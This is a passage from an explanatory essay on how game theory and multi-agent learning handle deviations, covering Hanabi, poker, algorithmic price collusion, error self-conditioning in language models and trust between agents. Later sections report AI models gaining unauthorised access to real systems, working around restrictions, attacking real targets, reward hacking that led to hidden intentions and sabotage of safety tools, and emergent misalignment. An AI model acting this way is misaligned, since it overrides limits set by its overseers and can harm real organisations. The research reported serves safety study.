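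Their main equilibrium concept fills the gap with a distribution that comes from outside the agents, such as a designer's knowledge that two agents run the same program. When an agent considers an action it would never take, it concludes that the world differs from the one it learned, and uses this distribution to predict what the others would do in that different world. The distribution may allow the other agents' plans to differ too, whereas Selten's theory holds everyone else's plans fixed.

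## How do multi-agent learning algorithms treat an unexpected move?

A game-playing program returns some action in every situation, so it always has a response to a surprising move. In some programs, the designers choose the assumptions about the co-player on which that response is based. In others, the response depends on what the program happened to encounter in training, and researchers have to force a deviation to find out what the program would do.

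### One policy for the past and another for the future

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They can give a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and they try to play cards in the right order for a shared score of up to 25. Programs that train with copies of themselves develop private conventions, such as one where naming a card's colour also means "play it now". A separately trained partner has different conventions, so its moves often don't fit the expected plan.

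Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, address this by separating what an agent assumes about past moves from what it assumes about future ones. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given what the agent has seen. The method starts from a fixed base policy π₀ and computes a new policy π₁ as follows:

1. The agent works out how likely each possible state of the game is, hidden cards included, as if π₀ had produced every move so far. Call this belief B₀(s | h), where s is a state and h is what the agent has seen.
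2. It values each action on the assumption that everyone will use π₁ from now on: Q(a | h) = Σₛ B₀(s | h) × [reward from a in s + expected later score under π₁].
3. It chooses better actions more often, with π₁(a | h) proportional to exp(Q(a | h)/T). The closer T is to zero, the more reliably it picks the best action.

In the simplest version, π₀ chooses at random, so Bayes' rule always applies. The agent also learns nothing from a partner's choice of hint beyond the fact that the hint reveals, such as that a card is green.

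Such an agent ignores the past and expects good play from now on, much like a player who believes in continuation consistency. But it expects its partner to follow π₁, regardless of the partner's actual plan.

Hu and colleagues use a small game to show why the separation matters. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn on a lamp, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for a gain of 1 point. Bob can decline to guess for a gain of 0.5 points.

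| Training method | What Alice expects of Bob | What Alice does | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | He knows her code for the lamp | Uses the lamp | 10 or −10, about equally often |
| Best reply to a random partner | He will guess at random | Ends the game | 1 |
| Off-belief learning | He sees no code in the lamp but will act sensibly | Pays to show him the pet | 5 |

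Off-belief learning can be repeated, using the policy learned at each level as the base policy for the next. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them. Because the temperature T is above zero, even poor moves have some probability, and worse moves have less. This is similar to Myerson's proper equilibrium.

The table below gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. Other-Play is an earlier method that stops agents from building conventions on interchangeable features, such as the five colours. The human-like program learned by imitating records of people's games.

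| Method | With itself | With separately trained copies | With the human-like program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Levels 1 and 4 both did far better than Other-Play when paired with the human-like program, but adding levels did not help with every partner. With a program that relied on hints about numbers, the score rose to 15.99 at level 2, then fell to 14.46 at level 4.

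An agent trained with off-belief learning doesn't adapt during a game. It uses the same base policy throughout, so it interprets a partner's tenth odd hint the same way as the first. Hu and colleagues point out that people commonly adjust to each other and even start new conventions as they play.

*Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) addresses this problem by training the belief model on games from many policies. The researchers then tested it on a policy they had left out of training. The Hanabi policies they used averaged 23.97 points with themselves but only 6.26 with each other, which suggests how misleading a belief based on one partner can be.

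### Poker bets outside the plan

Designers of poker programs first compute a strategy, called a *blueprint*, for a simplified game with only a few bet sizes. The co-player, who in poker is an opponent, may then bet some other amount, which *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) calls an *off-tree action*. Older programs rounded such a bet to a nearby size, for example by treating a $150 bet as $200.

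*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) instead had the program build and solve a new game starting right after the actual bet. This method significantly outperformed rounding and became a key part of Libratus, the first program to defeat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

To solve the new game, the program needs some assumption about the opponent's hidden cards. It could calculate their probabilities as if the opponent had followed the blueprint so far. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) explain in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that researchers call this *unsafe* because an opponent who had been playing differently would reach a situation that looks the same to the program, and the new strategy might do very badly against that opponent.

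The *safe* method gives the opponent a choice at the start of the new game. With each hand it might hold, the opponent can play on or take the amount it would have earned with that hand by playing its best against the blueprint. The program looks for a strategy that makes playing on no better than taking the amount, whatever the hand. Its overall strategy is then no more *exploitable* than the blueprint, meaning that a perfect opponent could win no more against it. This guarantee doesn't depend on why the opponent made the odd bet or what it does next.

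But the guarantee still allows bad play. In an example from Kubíček and colleagues, player 2 secretly picks heads or tails, and player 1 can try to match it or forfeit. Player 1 wins one unit from player 2 for a match, gets nothing for a mismatch, and loses one unit for a forfeit. Suppose the blueprint has player 1 forfeit half the time and pick heads the other half. Player 1 then averages 0 against heads and −0.5 against tails. In one standard form of the added choice, player 1 may keep this strategy, including the forfeits, because player 2 does no better by playing on than by taking the equivalent amount.

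One remedy is a limited kind of tremble that requires player 2 to play on with at least a small probability, which gives player 1 a reason to respond well. Player 1 then never forfeits, so its worst average result rises from −0.5 to at least 0. In standard test games, such refinements reduced exploitability by more than half in the best case, compared with unrefined solutions.

### Making use of an opponent's mistakes

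In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent, but it may not take full advantage of the opponent's mistakes. Suppose the opponent's best move is to end the game with 0 for both players, but it plays on by mistake, and the program can now win either 1 or 5. The program can take 1 and still be playing an equilibrium strategy, because losing 1 is already enough to make a careful opponent stop.

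Trembling-hand refinements would have the program take 5, so computer scientists have looked for fast ways to compute them. *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games* (Farina and Gatti, 2016) showed that linear programming can find Selten's version in zero-sum games. When the players' interests are not directly opposed, the problem is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020) describes a broader method that Farina, Gatti and Sandholm published in 2018. They write the equilibrium conditions as a linear program with an error rate ε and find the limit of its solutions as ε goes to zero.

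By November 2026, researchers had fast methods for computing several equilibrium refinements in zero-sum games. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) adds a method for a refinement in which worse mistakes at each decision are much rarer than lesser ones. In a refinement from 2021, only the opponent makes mistakes. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) limits mistakes to actions that everyone can see.

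A program that uses one of these refinements takes the gain from an opponent's mistake and then plays as if the opponent will return to equilibrium play, which is what Selten's theory assumes. Against an error-prone opponent, the program could often gain more by choosing moves that do well if the opponent errs again, but the opponent might also be pretending to be weak.

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed how a program can exploit such an opponent without giving up its guarantee. The program may risk only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes, and they call these gains *gifts*.

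Suppose the same players repeat the matching game. By choosing heads and tails equally often, player 2 can limit its average loss to 0.5 a round. If player 1 forfeits once, player 2 gains 1 where it would have expected to lose 0.5, so it is 1.5 ahead. If it then suspects that player 1 favours heads, it may want to choose tails every time. If it is wrong, it may lose 1 a round, 0.5 more than necessary. It can take this risk for three rounds and still do at least as well on average as if it had always played safe. Winnings from luck don't count, because bad luck would cancel them out over many games.

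A program that follows this rule can act on any theory of why the opponent erred, because the rule limits only how much the program can lose if the theory is wrong. Brown and Sandholm applied a related idea to re-solving in poker by letting the program give back some of the opponent's earlier gifts. Kubíček and colleagues note that this approach typically requires information from outside the part of the game being solved.

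### When to discard the old model

If an opponent may change its policy, an agent has to decide when surprising moves justify starting again with a new model. For example, a co-player might switch without warning between the two types from the section on hidden types, going from deviating on 1 per cent of steps to deviating on 30 per cent. One simple rule is to discard the old model after a set number of deviations, each within ten steps of the one before.

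| Deviations needed | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a real switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 steps | 3.3 steps |
| 2 | about 1,150 steps | 6.8 steps |
| 3 | about 12,000 steps | 10.3 steps |

Each extra deviation an agent waits for before reacting makes false alarms roughly ten times rarer and delays detection by about three and a half steps. If co-players switch about once every thousand steps, an agent that reacts to every deviation will have ten false alarms for each real switch, while one that waits for three deviations will have about one false alarm for every twelve real switches. Waiting seems better here unless using an outdated model for a few steps could do serious harm. If the old and new rates were closer, the delay would be much longer.

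DriftER, an algorithm that Pablo Hernandez-Leal and colleagues published in 2017, learns a model of the opponent, works out a good reply, and keeps checking the model's predictions to decide when to learn a new model.

Some switches produce no surprising moves at all, such as one from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation while both players are cooperating.

### Random exploration and trust

Many learning agents make unexpected moves by design. *Q-learning* is a method in which an agent keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it *explores* by acting at random. After each move, it adjusts one entry:

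new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation).

Here α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and γ is the weight on future rewards.

In *Decoding trust* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), two such agents played a trust game. One agent, the trustor, can keep 1 unit or hand it over, in which case it triples. The other agent can then return half, leaving each with 1.5, or betray the trustor by keeping all 3. The agents swapped roles after each round and remembered only the previous round.

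With a low α and a high γ, the agents first learned not to trust each other, then came to trust and return the money most of the time. After long training, a trustor handed over its money if its partner's last choice was to return half, and kept it if that choice was betrayal. The table has no separate entry for betrayals that happen by chance, so the trustor responds to every betrayal as if another will follow.

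Once the agents have settled, exploration works like Selten's independent trembles. Zheng and colleagues found that as ε increased, trust with a fair return became steadily less common and distrust combined with betrayal became more common, even though each random deviation was an isolated slip. Unlike the lenient players in the noisy prisoner's dilemma, an agent that remembers only one round cannot notice that betrayals have been rare.

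### Forcing one firm to cut its price

In pricing experiments, exploration usually fades away during training. Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported the best-known of these experiments in 2020. Two Q-learning agents set prices for competing firms, choosing from 15 prices in each period and remembering only each firm's last price. Their prices settled well above the competitive level, and they earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made.

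Calvano and colleagues then forced one agent to undercut the other for one period. The other agent cut its price too, and after about five to seven periods both prices returned to their earlier levels. The researchers interpreted this as a learned punishment followed by forgiveness. If they were right, the agents had learned a plan for dealing with deviations, and this plan kept prices high.

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, showed that strategies with no punishment scheme can produce the same price pattern. Then Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that a forced price *rise* also sets off a price war. This is odd if the purpose is to stop cheating, since a firm gains when its rival charges more. It doesn't settle the matter, though, because a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the agreed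 price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran the most detailed test so far in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents, switched learning off, and examined what each agent would do after every possible combination of last prices.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force a one-period price cut | Prices return to their earlier pattern in 98% of pairs, and the cut loses money in 92% |
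| Force a one-period price rise | The rival cuts its price in 94% of pairs |
| Start from every possible combination of prices | In 89% of pairs, prices always end up in the same pattern |
| Pair agents from separate training runs | The price premium falls by 80% |
| Calculate each agent's best plan against its partner | It would earn 17.5% more on average |

A one-period price cut is therefore usually unprofitable, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best response is usually a longer, profitable plan that takes the rival's reactions into account. In five pairs trained until their policies were stable, the average gain was smaller, at 10.4 per cent. The return to high prices is also weak evidence of forgiveness if almost every starting point leads there. Even pairs with randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices about 70 per cent of the time, though more slowly.

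The agents could have stored a real punishment rule, because the researchers wrote two by hand that fit in the same table. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think training left most of the table almost untouched, because the agents keep visiting the same few situations as exploration fades. The entries for other situations keep their starting values or reflect a handful of old experiences. The researchers compare the result to a self-confirming equilibrium.

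In Calvano's design, as den Boer and colleagues describe it, each starting value is the profit an agent would earn if its rival chose among all prices at random forever. Where training has not changed these values, the agent responds to a deviation as if its rival will keep choosing prices at random. Other values were last updated when the rival was still exploring and had a different policy.

Other work suggests that Q-learning can produce genuine conditional strategies. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which firms return to the competitive price after a deviation and then raise prices step by step. In the simpler market studied in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful algorithms learned *win-stay lose-shift*, which means repeating a choice that worked and changing one that didn't.

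An algorithm that uses a neural network can apply what it has learned to prices it has rarely encountered. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested one called soft actor-critic, which reached high prices in about 50,000 periods, versus roughly a million for Q-learning. A forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of tests, and when a cut was profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a per cent. In one run that Frick examined closely, prices recovered after a small cut but fell to near the competitive level after a large one.

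### Language models that set prices

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, forced agents built on language models to deviate. They copied a running market, made one agent cut its price by 10 per cent in the copy, and compared its rival's behaviour in the copy and the original. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against different rivals.

When the model trained against copies of itself, it learned to charge a fixed markup and ignore its rival's price. When it trained against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep its price high. Two models trained against the copying rival charged about twice their costs when paired, but neither reacted when the other cut its price, so either could profit by cutting. The copying rival had never cut its price first, so the model had no practice responding to a rival that did.

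The model learned to match price cuts when trained against a rival that often undercut it. Two copies of this model also charged about twice their costs, and in four of nine training runs they made a 10 per cent price cut unprofitable. An observer could not have told from prices alone which pair would respond to a deviation.

A price war would have stopped the rival from undercutting and earned more than matching its price, but no language model learned this without help. In each run, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a price cut. Tran and Yu then replaced one response in ten with a price war during training. The model learned the tactic in all four runs, but in three of them it used price wars only in situations like those where the researchers had forced them.

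Earlier evidence about language models came from what they wrote and how their prices moved together. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises work by Fish and colleagues that found signs of punishment and of a fear of price wars. Tran and Yu reproduced the price correlation with an agent told to consider only the current period, and such an agent has no reason to punish anyone. Only GPT-5.2 clearly retaliated among the nine pricing agents they tested without extra training, matching a 10 per cent price cut in full. The open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses, but did not retaliate when a rival cut its price.

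## Are the deviations of AI agents isolated slips?

Selten assumed that a player's slips are independent from one decision to the next. Researchers can test this assumption on AI agents built on language models in ways that would be impossible with people. They can run the same model from the same point hundreds of times, or change the record of its earlier moves and see whether its next move changes.

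### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a long task that required no planning. Each model had a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers checked whether the model had added the number correctly to its own previous total, so one error did not make later turns count as errors.

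If a model got each step right with the same probability p, independently of the others, it would complete t steps without error with probability pᵗ. With 99 per cent accuracy per step, it would have about an even chance of completing 69 steps without error. In tests of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

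Part of the fall could come from the growing length of the record. To separate this from the effect of the errors, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and chose how many were wrong. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfectly accurate when a long record was correct, but they too made more errors when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more.

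In the box experiment, by contrast, a first mistake mostly showed which people were error-prone. Here the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so those errors must have caused the later ones. Even an observer who knows exactly how error-prone a model is should therefore expect more errors after seeing one. The model's average error rate may not show this pattern. For example, a model that errs 1 per cent of the time after a correct step and 20 per cent of the time after an error would err on only about 1.2 per cent of steps overall.

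Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did much better. When Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because the training of reasoning models rewards success at a task more than likely continuations of a text. It may also be because the record leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn afresh. Removing older turns from the record helped models without reasoning, but telling models to check their earlier answers had mixed results.

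Most agents in 2026 reason before they act, but on longer tasks their errors may still persist. Sinha and colleagues examined failed attempts at three more realistic sets of tasks and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because whether a step was correct is often a matter of judgement.

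In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence otherwise. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests that earlier parts of the task affected how the model interpreted later evidence, even though it reasoned before acting.

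### Wrong turns in conversation

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task. Each model received the instructions either all at once or piece by piece from a simulated user. Performance was 39 per cent lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, and the models did not recover after a wrong turn. They lost some of their ability to do the tasks, but most of the drop in performance came from less reliable results.

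Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even the most advanced models still do worse when instructions arrive in pieces. They trained small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to respond to a request in pieces as they would to the complete request. These models then recovered 92 to 100 per cent of the performance they had with complete instructions.

Researchers disagree about what causes the drop. Laban and Hayashi attribute it to unreliable models. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misunderstand what the user wants. They significantly reduced the drop with a method aimed at such misunderstandings.

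If the model deviated because it is unreliable, its next move is hard to predict. But if it deviated because it misunderstood the request, it may be following a sensible plan for the wrong task, and an observer who works out the task can predict quite well what it will do. In either case, the observer should not expect the model to return to the original plan unaided.

### Random errors and systematic ones

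Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They usually ran each model at least 30 times on the same task and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct result, and *variance* measures how much its attempts differ from one another. The researchers call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors show no consistent pattern.

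They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models (o3-mini and o4-mini) and the Qwen3 family on exam-style questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Even within a single question or repair task, attempts with more reasoning or actions than usual were more incoherent, although their results were about as good. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and sometimes less, on the hardest ones.

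Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers infer that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. In Battigalli and De Vito's terms, such a model would have a good plan but often fail to carry it out.

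Treating variance as a sign of slips and bias as a sign of plans is roughly right for predicting a fresh attempt at the same task, since an error that comes mostly from variance will probably not recur. But the measure compares whole attempts, so it does not show whether one deviation makes another more likely within the same attempt. Three imaginary agents that repeatedly attempt a ten-step task can illustrate this.

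| Agent's behaviour | Error due to variance | Chance of deviating next, just after a deviation | Chance of repeating a given deviation in a new attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviates at each step with probability 10%, independently | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Chooses a wrong approach in 10% of attempts, then deviates at every step | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| Always deviates at step 3 and nowhere else | 0% | 0% | 100% |

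(If a step goes wrong with probability q, its squared bias is q² and its variance is q(1 − q), so variance makes up 1 − q of the error.)

The first agent slips as Selten assumed. The second has the same error-incoherence, but after its first deviation, an observer should expect it to deviate at every remaining step. By the same calculation, rare misconduct will always look mostly random. If a model does something harmful in 2 per cent of attempts, 98 per cent of that error counts as variance, even if the model follows a careful plan each time it does so.

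Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They note that variance usually builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world often cannot average over several attempts, because it cannot undo the first one and try again.

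The researchers believe training rewarded roughly the right behaviour for the tasks they studied. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models become more capable.

### Does one bad act predict others?

Some experiments have tested what happens when training rewards or demonstrates the wrong thing. *Emergent misalignment* is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow area of training to unrelated situations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment by Betley and colleagues, who further trained models on computer code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code and also behaved in toxic and problematic ways in response to general requests. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

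The problem did not spread when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. The implied purpose of the code therefore seems to have mattered. This gives an observer some reason to worry less about a questionable act that has an innocent explanation.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, without doing the task as intended. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic studied how the effects of reward hacking can spread. Researchers trained an experimental model on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to develop Claude. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do these things.

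These experiments show that misconduct in different areas can have a common cause in training, but not that a single bad act is a sign of such training, because ordinary models also make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in a thousand has had training like that in Betley and colleagues' experiment and writes insecure code in 80 per cent of tasks, while the others do so in 5 per cent. After one piece of insecure code, the chance that the model had the bad training is only about 1.6 per cent. If the model also writes insecure code in a second, unrelated task, the chance rises to 20 per cent, and after a third, to 80 per cent.

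In the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, misconduct continued over long runs but stayed within a narrow range. Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, except in some cases where they tried to end the task. They did not try to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. A reckless act in those runs therefore suggested that the model would act recklessly again on the same task, but there was no evidence of a hidden goal. The tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its released models, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

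### Working around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Two of the four categories of action that Anthropic lists involve working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact.

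A workaround differs from a tremble because it helps the agent complete its task. Until it meets a restriction, an agent that plans to work around restrictions behaves exactly like one that plans to stop at them. Before the deviation, an observer who expected the agent to stop therefore could not have ruled out the other plan, even from a long record of good behaviour on tasks without restrictions.

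After an agent works around a restriction, the observer should expect more workarounds at later restrictions and normal behaviour elsewhere. An average deviation rate would hide this difference. If an agent meets a restriction once every 50 steps and works around half of them, it deviates on only 1 per cent of steps but has a 50 per cent chance of deviating at the next restriction. A list of incidents cannot show that chance, because it leaves out the times when the agent stopped at a restriction.

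IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. This action is harder than other cases to explain as a way around an obstacle.

The earlier incidents also show that a deviation can be very rare overall but common in a particular situation. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. But when it recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30 per cent of the time. The incidents may have been rare partly because few of the recorded runs gave a model the opportunity. Anthropic is unsure how far the simulated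 results apply to the real world, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

A single instance of good behaviour can be misleading too. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. Anthropic then restarted the model from various points in the same run, and it usually continued the attack.

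### What one copy reveals about the others

When a person makes a mistake, observers learn mainly about that person. Copies of an AI model share the same parameters and therefore the same tendencies, and they differ only in what they have seen and in the random sampling of their outputs. Levine and colleagues considered players whose types are related because they had similar teachers, and copies of a model are an extreme case.

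Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent) of a security exercise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran the exercise. In one of the incidents from the September assessment, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real target in each of four runs of the same exercise.

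Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a new model deviates in 1 per cent of runs of such an exercise and a 10 per cent chance that it deviates in 21 per cent. The chance that any given copy will deviate is then 3 per cent. If one copy deviates, the chance that the model has the higher rate rises to 70 per cent. The chance that another copy will deviate in the same exercise rises to 15 per cent, even if that copy has never done anything wrong.

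If extensive testing had already shown that the rate was 21 per cent, the observer would learn nothing new about the other copies from one copy's deviation. The copy that deviated might still become more likely to deviate again, because its record would now contain an error. Starting a new copy with an empty record can remove that added risk, but not the tendency that all copies share.

Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Each had nine wrong answers. If the models had chosen among these at random, about 23 per cent of them would have picked the most popular one. Its actual share varied fairly evenly across questions from 23 to 100 per cent, averaging about 60 per cent. The difficulty of the questions could explain why all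 the models failed, but not why so many chose the same wrong answer. Some questions may have had an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) made similar comparisons within three groups of 349, 71 and 20 models. Models often agreed even when they were wrong, and more accurate models made more similar errors. Two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was 99.87 per cent for a Google model and one from the company Writer, although the paper reports no known public information connecting them. Models' errors may therefore become more alike as the models improve.

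Correlated errors make it less useful to ask several models for a second opinion. If every pair of judgements has correlation ρ, n judgements are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of AI judges called *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By this formula, nine judgements would be equivalent to two independent ones if ρ were about 0.44.

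## Is continued trust safe among AI agents deployed together?

AI agents that work in the same system often act on each other's output. A coding agent builds on what a planning agent wrote, and a payments agent issues a refund because a customer-service agent asked for it. When one agent departs from its expected plan, the others may keep relying on it even though it will deviate again, or they may stop relying on it even though the deviation was a one-time error. An agent should guard more against whichever mistake would do more harm.

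### How much risk is worth taking?

Suppose that relying on a peer gains b if it keeps to its plan and loses L if it does not, while doing without the peer gains nothing. If the peer deviates with probability p, relying on it is worth (1 − p)b − pL. This is positive only when

p < b / (b + L).

With b = 1 and L = 9, the limit is 10 per cent. In the earlier example of reliable and unreliable co-players, one deviation raised the chance of another from 2.5 to 19 per cent, which reverses the decision. An agent that treated the deviation as an isolated slip would keep relying on the co-player and lose an average of 0.9 each time, whereas before the deviation it gained an average of 0.75.

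The limit rises if the agent can undo the damage. If L is 1, the limit is 50 per cent, and the agent should keep relying on the peer after the same deviation. If the step is irreversible and L is 99, the limit is 1 per cent, and the agent should not have relied on the peer even before the peer deviated.

Doing without the peer may also cause harm, such as a missed deadline. If doing so is worth f instead of zero, the limit becomes (b − f)/(b + L). When f is −2, the limit rises from 10 to 30 per cent, so the agent should keep relying on a peer with a 19 per cent chance of deviating.

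Often the agent can also check the peer's work and use it only if it is sound. If the check never errs and lowers the agent's payoff by k, the peer's expected value is (1 − p)b − k. Checking is better than using the work unchecked when p is above k/L, and better than doing without the peer when p is below 1 − k/b. The table uses b = 1, L = 9 and k = 0.5.

| Chance that the peer deviates | Rely on it | Check first | Do without it |
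|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 19% | −0.90 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 60% | −5.00 | −0.10 | 0 |

If the check lowered the agent's payoff by only 0.1, the agent should use it whenever the risk was between about 1 and 90 per cent. But a check that misses three faults in ten would be worth −0.20 at a risk of 19 per cent, so the agent should do without the peer. Such misses are likely when the checker and the peer run on the same model, because copies of a model tend to fail in the same places.

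These calculations treat each decision separately, but relying on a peer also shows how it behaves. An agent that drops a peer after one deviation may never learn that it was only a slip, much as the Anns who stayed Out never learned what the Bobs would do. If many decisions remain, it can be worth accepting a little more risk now to find out.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested how well language models choose between relying on an imperfect partner, checking its work, helping it and paying for a safeguard. Each model made this choice three times in each of 324 scenarios with stated probabilities and costs. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 97 per cent of scenarios, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.8 27B each did so in fewer than 60 per cent.

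Many of the errors were needless checks. In 32 scenarios where the best first choice was not to check, Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. One of these checks added a loss of 0.30 but reduced later expected losses by only 0.046. More than half of the needless checks could not have improved any later decision.

Some models also failed to learn from working with a partner. In one scenario, an agent could follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both had a slightly lower cost at first, but it would show only that at least one route had worked. Over all three decisions, its expected cost was 9.28, compared with 8.68 for following one adviser and seeing the result. In 15 scenarios with this structure, Sonnet 5 chose the more informative option once and Haiku 4.5 never did.

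### When agents trust too much

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six teams built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or inserted mistakes into its messages. The other agents were not told about the fault.

The damage depended on how the team was organised. Performance fell by 23.7 per cent in teams that worked in a chain, 10.5 per cent in teams whose members all talked to each other, and 5.5 per cent in hierarchies. Huang and colleagues think hierarchies did best because an agent at the top compared several versions of the same work. Performance fell far more on coding than on translation, where small errors matter less.

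Small errors could be more harmful than large ones. When the researchers raised the share of faulty lines in a message from 40 to 60 per cent, three of the teams did better, because other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. In all six systems, an agent could also get its peers to accept faulty code by commenting that a bug had been corrected.

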